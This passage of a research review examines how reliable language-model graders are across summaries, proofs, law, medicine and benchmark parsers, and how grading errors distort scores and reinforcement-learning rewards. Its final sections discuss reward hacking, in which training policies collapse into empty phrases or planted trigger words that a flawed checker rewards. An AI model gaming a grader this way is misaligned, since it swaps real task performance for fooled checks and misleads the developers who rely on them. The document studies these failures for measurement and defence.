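Most of the benefit came from fewer false alarms. Without the article, Gemini flagged 93% of the faulty sentences in FRANK but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the faulty sentences and only 31% of the correct ones. The source may also help a grader find more errors, but the evidence is less clear. On a larger RAGTruth sample with 562 marked errors, Gemini found 514 with the source and 366 without it when another model judged whether each complaint identified the marked error. The difference disappeared when any overlap between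 the quoted text and a marked error counted as finding it, because a grader that quotes most of an answer gets credit for almost every error in it.

The grader needs the right source, but it may not need all of it. Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini only the three source sentences nearest to each claim in the answer, about 11% of the text. It still found 98% as many errors as with the full source, though it raised slightly more false alarms. A source from a different question was worse than no source, and raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per correct answer.

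### When a reference can replace the source

Many benchmarks store a reference answer but not its source material. Kumar and colleagues tested whether the reference could replace the source on two kinds of task. The reference was a human-written summary of the same article in FRANK, and the one correct answer in a set of HaluEval questions. The table gives Gemini's balanced accuracy.

| Gemini also saw | FRANK summaries | HaluEval questions |
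|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Both | 0.618 | 0.903 |

For the questions, the reference worked better than the source, partly because a correct answer repeats the reference and is easy to recognise. But Gemini also caught slightly more of the wrong answers with the reference (88%) than with the source (85%).

When Gemini graded summaries, a reference summary was useless on its own and made the grading worse when added to the article. Two good summaries of an article can mention different facts, so a true sentence may have no counterpart in the reference. Gemini flagged 70% of the correct sentences when it had both texts, compared with 31% when it had only the article. It seems to have relied mainly on the reference, perhaps because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching an article. The result held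 up in two repeat runs, but it comes from one grader and one set of summaries.

Even the question can mislead a grader that has no source. On the HaluEval questions, removing the question raised balanced accuracy by 0.145. Gemini flagged 54% of the correct answers when it saw the question, but only 20% when it saw the answer alone. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led Gemini to recall its own answer and use it as a reference. That would be the same interference from parametric knowledge that Lee and colleagues found with swapped references. But the two prompts also differed in wording, so the experiment cannot confirm this explanation.

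### Revising an answer on a grader's advice

Developers often pass a grader's objections back to the model so that it can revise its answer. False alarms then do more damage, because the model may change something that was right. Kumar and colleagues measured this with IFEval, a set of prompts with requirements, such as length or format, that a program can check. The original responses met 84% of the requirements. The table shows the results after one revision.

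| What the model received | Requirements met afterwards | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report from a grader that saw only the response | 70% | 90 | 331 |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 98 | 56 |
| Report from a grader that also saw the prompt | 88% | – | – |
| Exact list of failed requirements | 90% | – | – |

A grader that cannot see the task is an extreme case. In a more realistic test on 300 responses, the grader saw the user's request but not the requirements, as when a developer puts them in a separate system prompt. Revising from the grader's reports still lowered the pass rate by 8.0 percentage points, whereas telling the model to revise without a report raised it by 5.9. On the HaluEval questions, where the grader saw the question but not the source, revising from the reports lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. Telling the model to revise without a report lowered it by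 3.0, and the difference is too small to show that the reports did any extra harm.

Graders that saw the full task did not always give useful advice either. Gemini saw the complete problem on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but its reports led the model to fix 23 solutions and break 29. The same procedure with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the grader raised accuracy by 5.7 points. Because the problems contained everything needed to check the arithmetic, the difference must come from how well each grader used that information.

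### Why proofs are hard to grade

Grading proofs depends heavily on this kind of skill. A sufficiently expert reader needs only the problem and the proof to judge it, because the whole argument is on the page. But one unjustified step can invalidate everything that follows, however convincing the rest looks.

A model can reach the right number by a bad argument, so checking the final answer doesn't show whether the proof is valid. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues had 13 experts with mathematical-olympiad experience judge 5,062 proofs by six models. On problems with a final answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its accuracy when the proof also had to be valid, and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%.

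In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report what look like excellent results for automatic proof grading. Their ProofAutoGrader gives Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, the proof, a reference solution and grading guidelines, and marks the proof from 0 to 7, as in the International Mathematical Olympiad. For each of 14 models, they averaged the marks on 30 basic problems and on 30 advanced ones, then compared these averages with those of human experts. The correlation was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones, where 1 means that the two sets of averages lie exactly on a rising straight line. For 170 internal systems on the advanced problems, it was 0.87.

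### How averages hide errors on single proofs

These correlations describe how well ProofAutoGrader compares *models*. They can be high even if it makes large errors on individual proofs, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. If the errors on single proofs are independent and have a standard deviation of σ points, the error in the average over 30 proofs has a standard deviation of σ/√30.

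The published scores allow a rough calculation. The human averages of the 14 models on the advanced problems have a standard deviation of about 1.16 points. Suppose a grader's marks for single proofs scatter around the human marks with a standard deviation of 2 points, which is a lot on a scale from 0 to 7. The error in each model's average would then be 2/√30 ≈ 0.37 points, and the expected correlation would be

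1.16 / √(1.16² + 0.37²) ≈ 0.95

So even a grader this erratic could match the published correlation. The wide spread in the models' scores also raises the correlation. Gemini Deep Think scored 65.7% on the advanced problems and the next best of the 14 models scored 37.6%, so Deep Think alone accounts for more than half of the variance in the human averages. Correlation is also unaffected by constant leniency or severity, so a grader that gave every proof one point too many would still have a correlation of 1.

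Luong and colleagues recommend checking individual grades by hand. They found that ProofAutoGrader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and sometimes marked down correct but unconventional solutions. In a separate test, five models sorted 1,000 individual proofs into four classes of about equal size, from incorrect to correct, and chose the right class for only 44% to 54% of them. But these graders saw no reference solution or guidelines, so their lower accuracy reflects both the missing material and the lack of averaging.

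Ospanov, Feng and colleagues' *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) gave graders one proof at a time, along with the reference solution and marking scheme. The researchers took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad and planted errors that should lower the score by a particular number of points. Two experts then graded the 48 resulting proofs. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so confusing a 1 with a 7 counts 36 times as much as confusing a 6 with a 7.

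The table shows how four models did in a single run with the ProofAutoGrader prompt. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference, which gives extra weight to large errors.

| Grader | Weighted kappa | Typical error (points) | Average mark compared with the experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.52 | 2.47 | 1.15 too low |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 0.42 | 2.84 | 1.78 too high |
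| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.32 | 3.60 | 1.97 too high |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.19 | 3.47 | 2.86 too high |
| One expert against the other | 0.76 | 1.09 | 0.08 difference |

If we subtract each grader's constant severity or leniency, the remaining scatter is 2.0 to 3.0 points. That is at or above the level assumed in the calculation, so some of these graders might still rank 14 very different models quite well. The original ProofAutoGrader uses a different model, which may be better at grading single proofs, but its high correlations alone don't show that.

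Other prompts and repeated sampling helped a little. None of the 14 models in the study's main comparison reached a weighted kappa of 0.70, even with the solution and marking scheme. Without them, the highest value was 0.53. Ospanov and colleagues also tried a method in which the model writes a justification for each possible mark and then repeatedly judges which justification is fairest. This raised Gemini's agreement to 0.63 and Qwen's to 0.57, but Kimi reached only 0.35.

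The planted errors may make this test harder than ordinary grading. Most of each proof is still correct, which could explain why three of the four graders were so generous. Mistakes that models make in their own proofs may be easier to spot. The sample is also small, at 48 proofs of six problems.

### Passing or failing a proof

Graders do better when they only have to pass or fail a proof. Grayzel (2026) tested this in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, using the 1,000 proofs that Luong and colleagues had released with human marks and counting a mark of 6 or 7 as a pass. The graders saw a reference solution. On a sample of 200 proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human decision 85.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.0%. Two inexpensive models did about as well, GPT-OSS-120B with 87.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with 86.0%. Grading the 200 proofs cost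 $32.45 with Opus and 32 cents with GPT-OSS.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because a grader that failed every proof in that sample would have reached 71.5% agreement. The error rates in the table are more informative. They cover the full 1,000 proofs, of which people passed about 34%. The true-negative rates follow from Grayzel's published precision and recall.

| Grader | Agreement | Good proofs passed (q1) | Bad proofs failed (q0) |
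|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.2% | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80.1% | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Majority of the three | 86.3% | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Pass only if all three pass it | 87.9% | 0.78 | 0.93 |

Requiring all three graders to agree before a proof passes reduces false positives but adds false negatives. Overall agreement with human grades hardly changes, so the rule doesn't make the graders better at reading proofs. Even under this rule, human graders had rejected about one in seven of the proofs that passed. That rate is much too high for a developer who uses passes as evidence that a theorem is proved, but a developer who only wants to compare models may be able to correct for it.

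Experts make mistakes too. In Dekoninck and colleagues' study, two experts agreed on 90.4% of the proofs they both judged. If each expert errs independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, which gives p ≈ 5%. GPT-5 agreed with the human labels on 89.3% of a test set of 292 proofs, and on 90.8% when its verdict was the majority of five attempts. An older model, GPT-4.1, agreed on 61.4%, slightly less than it would have scored by failing every proof.

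Of the four models that graded their own proofs, three were less accurate on those than on proofs by any of the others. For example, o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly and at least 84.8% of those by each of the other three. If a model makes a mistake in a proof because it misunderstands a step, it will probably have trouble finding that mistake when it grades the proof.

### What a reference solution adds

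Chandak and colleagues found that a correct reference is often all a grader needs to judge a final answer. A reference helps much less with proofs. When Dekoninck and colleagues gave graders the official solution, the graders' accuracy changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points. In the study by Ospanov and colleagues, adding the solution and marking scheme raised weighted kappa by 0.06 on average, but some smaller models did worse with them.

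The likely reason is that a proof can differ from the reference and still be valid. The grader still has to follow the argument, and a reference solution does not show which step is faulty. A reference can still help a grader that could not have solved the problem itself. Grayzel notes that in another study, by Naik and colleagues, cheap graders without references were about 10% less accurate than leading ones. This gap did not appear in the study that supplied references, but the two studies also used different proofs and models, so the reference may not be the only cause.

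### Law: definitions in other documents

Legal answers often depend on a source that is easy to overlook, because one regulation may take its definitions from another. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Korean fire-safety law. A floor counts as "windowless" if its openings cover no more than one thirtieth of the floor area, and windowless floors need extra equipment such as sprinklers. The fire-safety decree takes its method of measuring floor area from a decree under the Building Act, which requires measuring to the centrelines of the walls.

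Suppose an answer measures the area to the inner surface of the walls instead. A grader with only the fire-safety decree has no basis for rejecting that answer, even though the decree is relevant and appears to cover the question. Searching for text similar to the question may not turn up the second decree, because it is about buildings in general. Chae and colleagues retrieved more of the relevant provisions by following the citations between documents.

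A grader that lacks the second document should recognise that it can't decide. Chae and colleagues tested this ability in models that were answering questions, not grading. They wrote 3,395 multiple-choice questions that each required two linked provisions. With both provisions, the five models chose the right option 79% to 86% of the time. The researchers then withheld one provision, which made "cannot be determined" the right choice. GPT-4o chose it 72.1% of the time, and the other four chose it 43% to 54% of the time.

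Further training on legal texts made two of the models more likely to give an unsupported answer, although it improved their accuracy when they had both provisions. Legal knowledge and awareness of missing evidence are evidently separate skills. A grader with the same weakness would confidently grade answers it could not check, but this study did not test graders directly.

### Law: when examiners disagree

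In a Thai study, the examiners disagreed even though all the graders had the necessary documents. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three qualified examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 exam answers. Each saw the question, a reference answer, the candidate's answer and the official grading regulation.

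Under the regulation, the mark depends on whether the conclusion is right and how good the reasoning is. A right conclusion earns 7 or 8 points out of 10 with good reasoning, but at most 1 with unusable reasoning. A wrong conclusion with good reasoning can earn up to 4. The mark therefore depends heavily on how the examiner classifies the reasoning, and the regulation gives no detailed instructions for classifying it.

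The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative when markers disagree more than they would by chance. α was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among three leading models. On the ten answers to two of the questions, examiners and models were equally consistent, with an α of 0.75. The difference came entirely from the five answers to the remaining question, where the examiners' α was −0.34.

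That question was about a company director's authority to bind the company. Three candidates reached the right conclusion but cited only the general rule. They omitted the exception for people who deal with the company in good faith, which the conclusion depends on. Two examiners treated the reasoning as good and gave 6 to 8 points, while the third treated it as unusable and gave 1 or 2. The regulation has no rule for this omission.

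Most models graded these three answers much as the two lenient examiners did. Of the 26 models, 22 gave average marks of about 5 to 8, three averaged between 3 and 5, and the smallest version of GPT-5.4 averaged 2.33. No model consistently gave marks as low as the strict examiner's.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that models reproduce the majority reading and miss a legitimate minority one. The evidence is thin because it rests on three answers and one strict examiner, whose reading might be unusual among Thai examiners. Their warning about choosing graders is more convincing. If a developer picks the model that agrees best with a panel's average, a model that shares the minority reading will score worse and be rejected. High agreement among the remaining models would then not show whether the majority's lenient reading is correct.

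A stronger grader can't settle a disagreement like this, because no document contains the rule it would need. The Bar Council could settle it by deciding how many marks to deduct for the omission and adding that to the regulation. Until it does, any single mark for these answers depends on the grader's own choice.

### Essays and medical advice

This kind of disagreement is normal in essay marking. Akarajaradwong and colleagues cite earlier research in which even trained markers did not converge on one true score, though training and joint review raised their agreement. The examiners in the Thai study had not compared their standards beforehand. If they had, they might have agreed more closely, but the gap in the regulation would have been harder to notice.

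Averaging marks can hide disagreement between examiners. If two examiners give an answer 7 points and the third gives 1.5, the average is about 5.2, a mark none of them considered right. A grader trained or selected to predict such averages learns a compromise between two standards. Keeping the individual marks lets researchers check whether a grader applies one of the standards consistently.

Developers also need to choose the minimum level of agreement carefully. Ospanov and colleagues cite a weighted kappa of 0.70 as acceptable for automated scoring in education. A grader could reach that level because most essays in a set are easy to mark, yet still be unreliable on those near the pass mark. Severity matters too, because a grader that takes one point off every essay will fail some candidates who should have passed.

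Medical advice can raise all of these difficulties at once. Whether ibuprofen is safe for a patient may depend on a kidney test in their record. The grader has to see the test result, know that ibuprofen can harm weak kidneys, and apply some standard for how clearly the answer must warn of the risk.

The clinician-written criteria in HealthBench supply part of the medical knowledge a grader may lack. If a criterion requires a warning about ibuprofen and kidney disease, the grader doesn't have to know the pharmacology. But the criterion can't replace a missing test result, and clinicians may disagree about whether "check with your doctor first" is enough of a warning. A comparison with one clinician can't distinguish a grader's mistake from a disagreement among clinicians, so a useful check needs several clinicians to judge the same answers against the same criteria.

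## How grading errors enter benchmark scores

A benchmark turns thousands of verdicts into one number, and the grader's mistakes shift that number. For pass-or-fail grading, the observed pass rate is q1 × θ + (1 − q0) × (1 − θ), where θ is the true share of correct answers. Solving for θ gives a correction:

estimated θ = (observed pass rate + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

The grader in the earlier example had q1 = 0.95 and q0 = 0.80, and it passed 65% of the answers. The formula gives (0.65 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60, which is the true share of correct answers. This works because the grader would pass 20% of the answers if all of them were wrong and 95% if all of them were correct, and the observed 65% lies 60% of the way from 20% to 95%.

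Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In their paper on reporting graders' scores, Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model graders and work out how uncertain the corrected score is.

### How many labels the correction needs

Developers estimate the rates q1 and q0 from a calibration set, which contains answers that people label and the grader also grades.

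Suppose the calibration set has m1 correct answers and m0 wrong ones, and the grader has a pass rate of p on n further answers. The variance of the corrected score is then approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

The three terms in the numerator come from the limited number of graded answers, the uncertainty in q0, and the uncertainty in q1. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance on each side of the estimate. The interval Lee and colleagues recommend also adjusts slightly for small samples.

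In the example, with 1,000 graded answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the corrected score is 60% plus or minus 6.7 points. The uncorrected score is 65% plus or minus 3 points, a narrower interval that excludes the true value. Lee and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7. Intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true value, except at a few values of θ, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

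Grading more answers shrinks only the first term. Even with unlimited answers, the interval in the example would be plus or minus 5.4 points, and only more human labels could narrow it further.

The correction is unstable when the grader is poor because its denominator, q0 + q1 − 1, is then close to zero. When the denominator is 0.75, an error of one point in the pass rate moves the corrected score by 1.3 points. When it is 0.10, as with q1 = 0.60 and q0 = 0.50, the same error moves the score by 10 points. When q0 + q1 = 1, the grader passes the same share of wrong answers as of correct ones, so its pass rate contains no information about θ and the formula divides by zero.

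If people have to label answers anyway, a developer could skip the grader and report the share those people marked correct. In the example, 200 labels on a random sample of the model's answers would give an interval of plus or minus 6.8 points, almost the same as the corrected score's, so the grader adds very little for a single model. Lee and colleagues show that if q1 and q0 are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 before the grader can improve on the labels alone, even with unlimited graded answers. None of the seven graders they tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval.

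A grader saves more labour if developers can estimate q1 and q0 from one labelled set of answers and reuse the estimates for many models. But this works only if the grader makes errors at the same rates on every model's answers.

### How a ranking reverses

Suppose two models take the same benchmark. The grader accepts 95% of the correct answers from both, but it rejects 95% of model A's wrong answers and only 75% of model B's, perhaps because B's errors are subtler.

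| | True share correct | q1 | q0 | Pass rate | Corrected with its own rates | Corrected with A's rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.590 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.635 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Model B is 5 points less accurate than model A, but its benchmark score is 4.5 points higher. Correcting each model's score with the grader's error rates for that model restores the right order. Correcting both scores with the error rates for A increases B's false lead to 5 points.

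Correcting both pass rates with the same q0 and q1 cannot fix a reversed ranking. The formula adds the same number to both pass rates and divides both by the same number, so the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by q0 + q1 − 1. If the grader is better than chance but imperfect, this widens the gap and leaves the order unchanged.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* examines this danger. The paper calls q0 + q1 − 1 the grader's J (Youden's index) and the difference in J between two models ΔJ. In one simulation, the true gap between the models was 5 points and J was 0.3 for the first model. The comparison based on shared rates became more biased as ΔJ grew, and by ΔJ = 0.3 it was worse than the raw comparison.

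The paper also tests real answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro questions. Two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, received each model's reasoning without the final letter and judged whether it led to the correct option. The answer key determined which answers were actually correct. A third of the questions were used for calibration, and the shared rates were estimated from Qwen's answers alone.

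On the biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The table shows the estimates of this lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Correction with shared rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Correction with separate rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
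| PPI++ with separate labels | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) | 13.3 (8.2 to 18.5) |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error much larger. The main cause was a difference in q1, as Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, so even correcting each model with its own rates gave an interval too wide to be useful.

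PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, was the only method that put the right model ahead. It starts from the human-labelled accuracy on the calibration set and adjusts it by a weighted difference between the grader's pass rates on the test answers and on the calibration answers. The weight shrinks when the grader is poor, which keeps the estimate close to the human-labelled accuracy and avoids dividing by a number near zero. But it overstated Gemma's lead, and neither interval contains the true value. Gemma may have done unusually well on the one-third of questions used for calibration.

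On the mathematics questions, the problem was harder to detect from ΔJ, because its intervals included zero for both graders. Gemma led the other model by only 0.3 points, but the shared correction put it behind by 8.9 points with one grader and 5.7 with the other, and neither of those intervals included zero. A small ΔJ is therefore not enough to justify shared rates when two models are close.

These graders had an unusually hard task, because they saw neither a reference nor the final answer. The answer key also counts a correct letter as correct even when the reasoning behind it is bad, so some of the graders' "errors" may have been sound judgments of the reasoning. A grader with a reference would probably have a much higher J. The example still shows that q1 can differ by 24 points between two models on the same questions.

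The paper ends with a checklist for reports of grader-based scores. In shortened form, it asks developers to:

- say whether the scores are raw or corrected, and by what method
- treat a comparison of models as a separate problem from scoring one model
- say how many labelled answers they used and whether the models shared them
- give confidence intervals and say which sources of randomness they include
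- report q0, q1 and J, with intervals
- report ΔJ, with an interval, when comparing models
- make weaker claims when J is low or ΔJ is large

Separate calibration can also make a ranking worse if there are too few labels. Lee and colleagues tested how often graders recovered the exact human ranking of six models on Chatbot Arena, over 100 random splits of the data into calibration and test sets.

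| Grader | Share of data used for calibration | Exact ranking, raw scores | Exact ranking, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw scores gave the right ranking most of the time, and a correction based on few labels added more error through noise than it removed by reducing bias. With four times as many labels, the correction helped. Some models were hard to rank because people preferred them at similar rates, such as 35.8% of comparisons for Alpaca-13B and 30.0% for FastChat-T5-3B.

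### Changing the grader on the same answers

The table also shows how much the choice of grader can matter. All three graders judged the same pairs of replies, yet GPT-4.1's raw scores usually produced the human ranking and Gemini-3-Flash's never did. On the MMLU-Pro engineering questions, changing the grader from Mistral Large to Gemma 4 31B cut Gemma 3's apparent lead over Qwen from 9.3 points to its true value of 1.2.

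A large audit of cybersecurity benchmarks found that changing the grader had almost no effect on scores. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 48,662 questions from eight benchmarks and had GPT-5.4 grade all 486,620 responses against the correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then regraded the same responses from nine of the models on 22 of the 23 tasks. The two graders gave the same verdict 99.6% of the time, and no model's score changed by more than 0.22 points. GPT-5.4's own score changed the most, and it was higher when GPT-5.4 was the grader.

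This agreement is less informative about free text than the number of calls suggests, because about 85% of the calls concerned multiple-choice questions, where the grader only had to find the chosen option and compare it with the key. Most of the other 72,100 calls graded short answers, such as a weakness category or the name of an attacker. Still, the contrast with Chatbot Arena is to be expected if changing the grader matters most when there is no reference answer.

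The audit needed a rule for grading answers that mention the right item without settling on it. In one case, Llama-3.3 was asked to match a software flaw to its category in a standard list. It named the correct category, CWE-79, early on, but then went back and forth between other categories and never gave a final choice. The grader was instructed to extract only an answer the model had committed to, without inferring or improving one, so it recorded "NONE" and failed the answer.

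This rule is part of the grading standard, and a more lenient benchmark could reasonably give some credit. The rule suits this task because the question asked for a last line containing only the category. Giving credit for any mention would also reward answers that list every possible category.

Berriche and colleagues checked how reliably GPT-5.4 applied the rule. It recorded "NONE", meaning no committed answer, 1,733 times, and Sonnet agreed in 94.6% of these cases. People confirmed all 80 verdicts in a random sample. They also checked a harder sample of 120 verdicts and found 113 correct. Half of this sample were "NONE" cases, and half were cases where a simple text-matching program disagreed with the grader. The 7 errors included crediting answers that the model had not committed to and missing answers that it had committed to.

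### Errors made before any grader reads the answer

Many benchmarks use a parser instead of a language model to read answers. A parser is a short program that searches the text for a letter or a code. When it misreads an answer, the resulting error in the score is unrelated to a language model's understanding.

In their audit, Berriche and colleagues found an extreme case in the benchmark CTI-Bench. Gemma-4 answered 1,000 questions, but the parser could read only two of the answers. Both were correct, and the benchmark excluded the rest, so the model scored 100%. Counting the unreadable answers as wrong gives 0.2%. The score was 70.9% under the audit's standard procedure, which used GPT-5.4 to read the answers and also changed other settings.

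Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, studied the parsers in eight benchmarks of questions about images. They stored the answers of five small open models and varied only how the parsers handled answers in which they found no option. In such cases, the parser for MMAD, a benchmark about faults in industrial parts, picks the option spelled most like the answer. When asked a yes-or-no question about a defect, one model replied that the object was a nail. The parser counted this as "Yes", which happened to be correct.

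Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% on MMAD's 1,670 questions under this rule, and 44.4% with unreadable answers marked wrong. For Llama-3.2-11B, the scores were 74.1% and 52.2%. The other three models always gave a clear letter, so the rule did not change their scores.

Both rules misgraded some replies. Hasan and Lwowski had people review 110 of the unreadable replies without seeing the correct answers. The models had chosen an option in only 23% of them, but the spelling rule marked 72% correct. Failing them all would have wrongly penalized the 17% that gave the correct answer in words.

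Using a language model to read the replies reduces this kind of error. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with the human readers about what the model had answered in 127 of 130 replies, including 20 easy ones. The benchmark MathVista has a language model extract the answer before it applies a similar spelling rule. Without that step, the rule would have added 10 points to one score. With the step, the rule changed it by 0.9 points.

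A model that always gives a clear answer can still lose points if the parser extracts the wrong letter. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking repeats the options while it reasons, and MMAD's published code includes some parser versions that keep the first letter found and others that keep the last. The model scored 68.9% with the first letter and 78.4% with the last, which was the model's actual answer.

In principle, a developer could treat the parser as part of the grader and use q0 and q1 to correct for the errors of both. But parser errors depend heavily on each model's habits, as the MMAD results show, so using the same rates for every model would be especially misleading. Storing the answers, fixing the parser and scoring them again is better. Parser errors may affect rankings less than scores. Hasan and Lwowski found no reliable change in ranking when they varied only the rule for unreadable answers,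 although fixing ScienceQA's parser moved Llama from last place to fourth.

### Where a corrected score can still go wrong

The correction adjusts the average score but doesn't change individual verdicts. In the worked example, the grader passed 650 answers, of which 80 were wrong. The formula recovers the true total of 600 correct answers, but it can't identify which of the passed answers were wrong. That is enough to estimate a model's accuracy but not to decide whether a particular proof or legal answer is sound. The correction also assumes the human labels are correct, so it reproduces any mistakes in them.

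The formula can also fail when the new answers differ in some ways from those in the calibration set. If only the share of correct answers changes, q1 and q0 stay the same and the formula still works. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where 50% of the test answers and between 25% and 75% of the calibration answers were correct. Methods like PPI++ became biased in these simulations. The MMLU-Pro results are consistent with this because PPI++ there used labels on each model's own answers to randomly chosen questions from the same set.

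The formula also fails if the model starts making a different kind of mistake. Suppose an update to the model in the worked example leaves it 60% correct but makes its wrong answers more convincing, so the grader rejects fewer of them and q0 falls from 0.80 to 0.60. The pass rate rises to 0.57 + 0.16 = 0.73. Correcting it with the old rates gives (0.73 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 0.71, so the model appears to have gained 11 points when its accuracy has not changed. The interval would not reflect this error, because it only accounts for the limited number of answers.

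Lee and colleagues suggest estimating q1 and q0 separately for groups such as short and long answers, then combining the corrected scores. This helps if the developer knows which features affect the grader, but each group needs its own labels. People have to label some of the new model's answers to detect a change nobody anticipated.

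## How grading errors enter reward models and training

In reinforcement learning, a grading error changes the model, whereas in a benchmark it only misstates how good the model is. The model being trained, called the policy, typically writes several answers to each question, and the grader scores them. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely, whether or not the scores were correct.

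Grading errors can affect the policy in three ways. In the simplest, the grader's verdict is the reward, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Under a rubric, the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the grader marks as met, so misjudging one criterion changes the reward by that criterion's share of the total weight. Developers can also use a grader's verdicts as labels to train a separate reward model, which then scores the policy's answers. Random errors in the labels partly cancel out because the reward model is fitted to many examples, but if the grader regularly gives credit for a confident opening, the reward model can learn to do the same.

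### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a grader's errors are random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. If the policy answers correctly with probability p, the pass-rate identity gives

expected reward = (1 − q0) + (q0 + q1 − 1) × p

With q0 = 0.90 and q1 = 0.95, this is 0.10 + 0.85p. A correct answer earns 0.95 on average and a wrong one 0.10, so the difference between them is 0.85 instead of 1. The constant 0.10 has no effect, because training compares each answer with the group's average. Random errors therefore multiply the signal by 0.85, but training still pushes the policy towards correct answers. This factor is the grader's J. When J is 0, the rewards carry no information about correctness, and when J is negative, wrong answers earn more on average than correct ones.

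Now suppose that the same grader passes one particular empty phrase 70% of the time, whatever the question. A policy that always replies with this phrase earns an average reward of 0.70. A policy that tries to answer each question and is right 30% of the time earns only 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.355, and it would have to be right about 71% of the time to earn 0.70. A developer who measured q0 before training could still have found 0.90, because the untrained model hardly ever used the phrase. Training can then collapse into such a phrase, as in the run that collapsed into "Thought Process:".

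A policy can exploit such an error only if it sometimes produces the reply that triggers it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues that planted such errors in the checker for arithmetic tasks. When the checker rewarded answers for containing the word "python", the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. When the trigger was the opening "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because using the trigger gave too little advantage over ordinary answers. The damage depended on this advantage multiplied by how often the policy used the trigger at the start of training.

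### Correcting the reward

If a developer knows q0 and q1, the formula that corrects a benchmark score can also correct each reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call this the backward correction:

corrected reward = (reward + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

With the rates above, the reward for a pass becomes 1.06 and the reward for a fail becomes −0.12. Individual rewards can still be wrong, but correct answers average 1 and wrong answers average 0. As with benchmark scores, the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is close to zero.

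Their forward correction needs only q1. It gives a passed answer a weight of 1 − q1 and a failed answer a weight of −q1, here 0.05 and −0.95. A correct answer then averages 0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0, and a wrong one averages 0.10 × 0.05 − 0.90 × 0.95 = −0.85. Rewards of 0.85 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one would push the policy in the same direction, because adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the expected update.

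The common training method GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) would undo a correction made to the rewards before it normalizes them. It subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. With only two possible rewards, the result is the same whether they are 0 and 1 or −0.12 and 1.06. Cai and colleagues therefore put the corrected values directly into the update.

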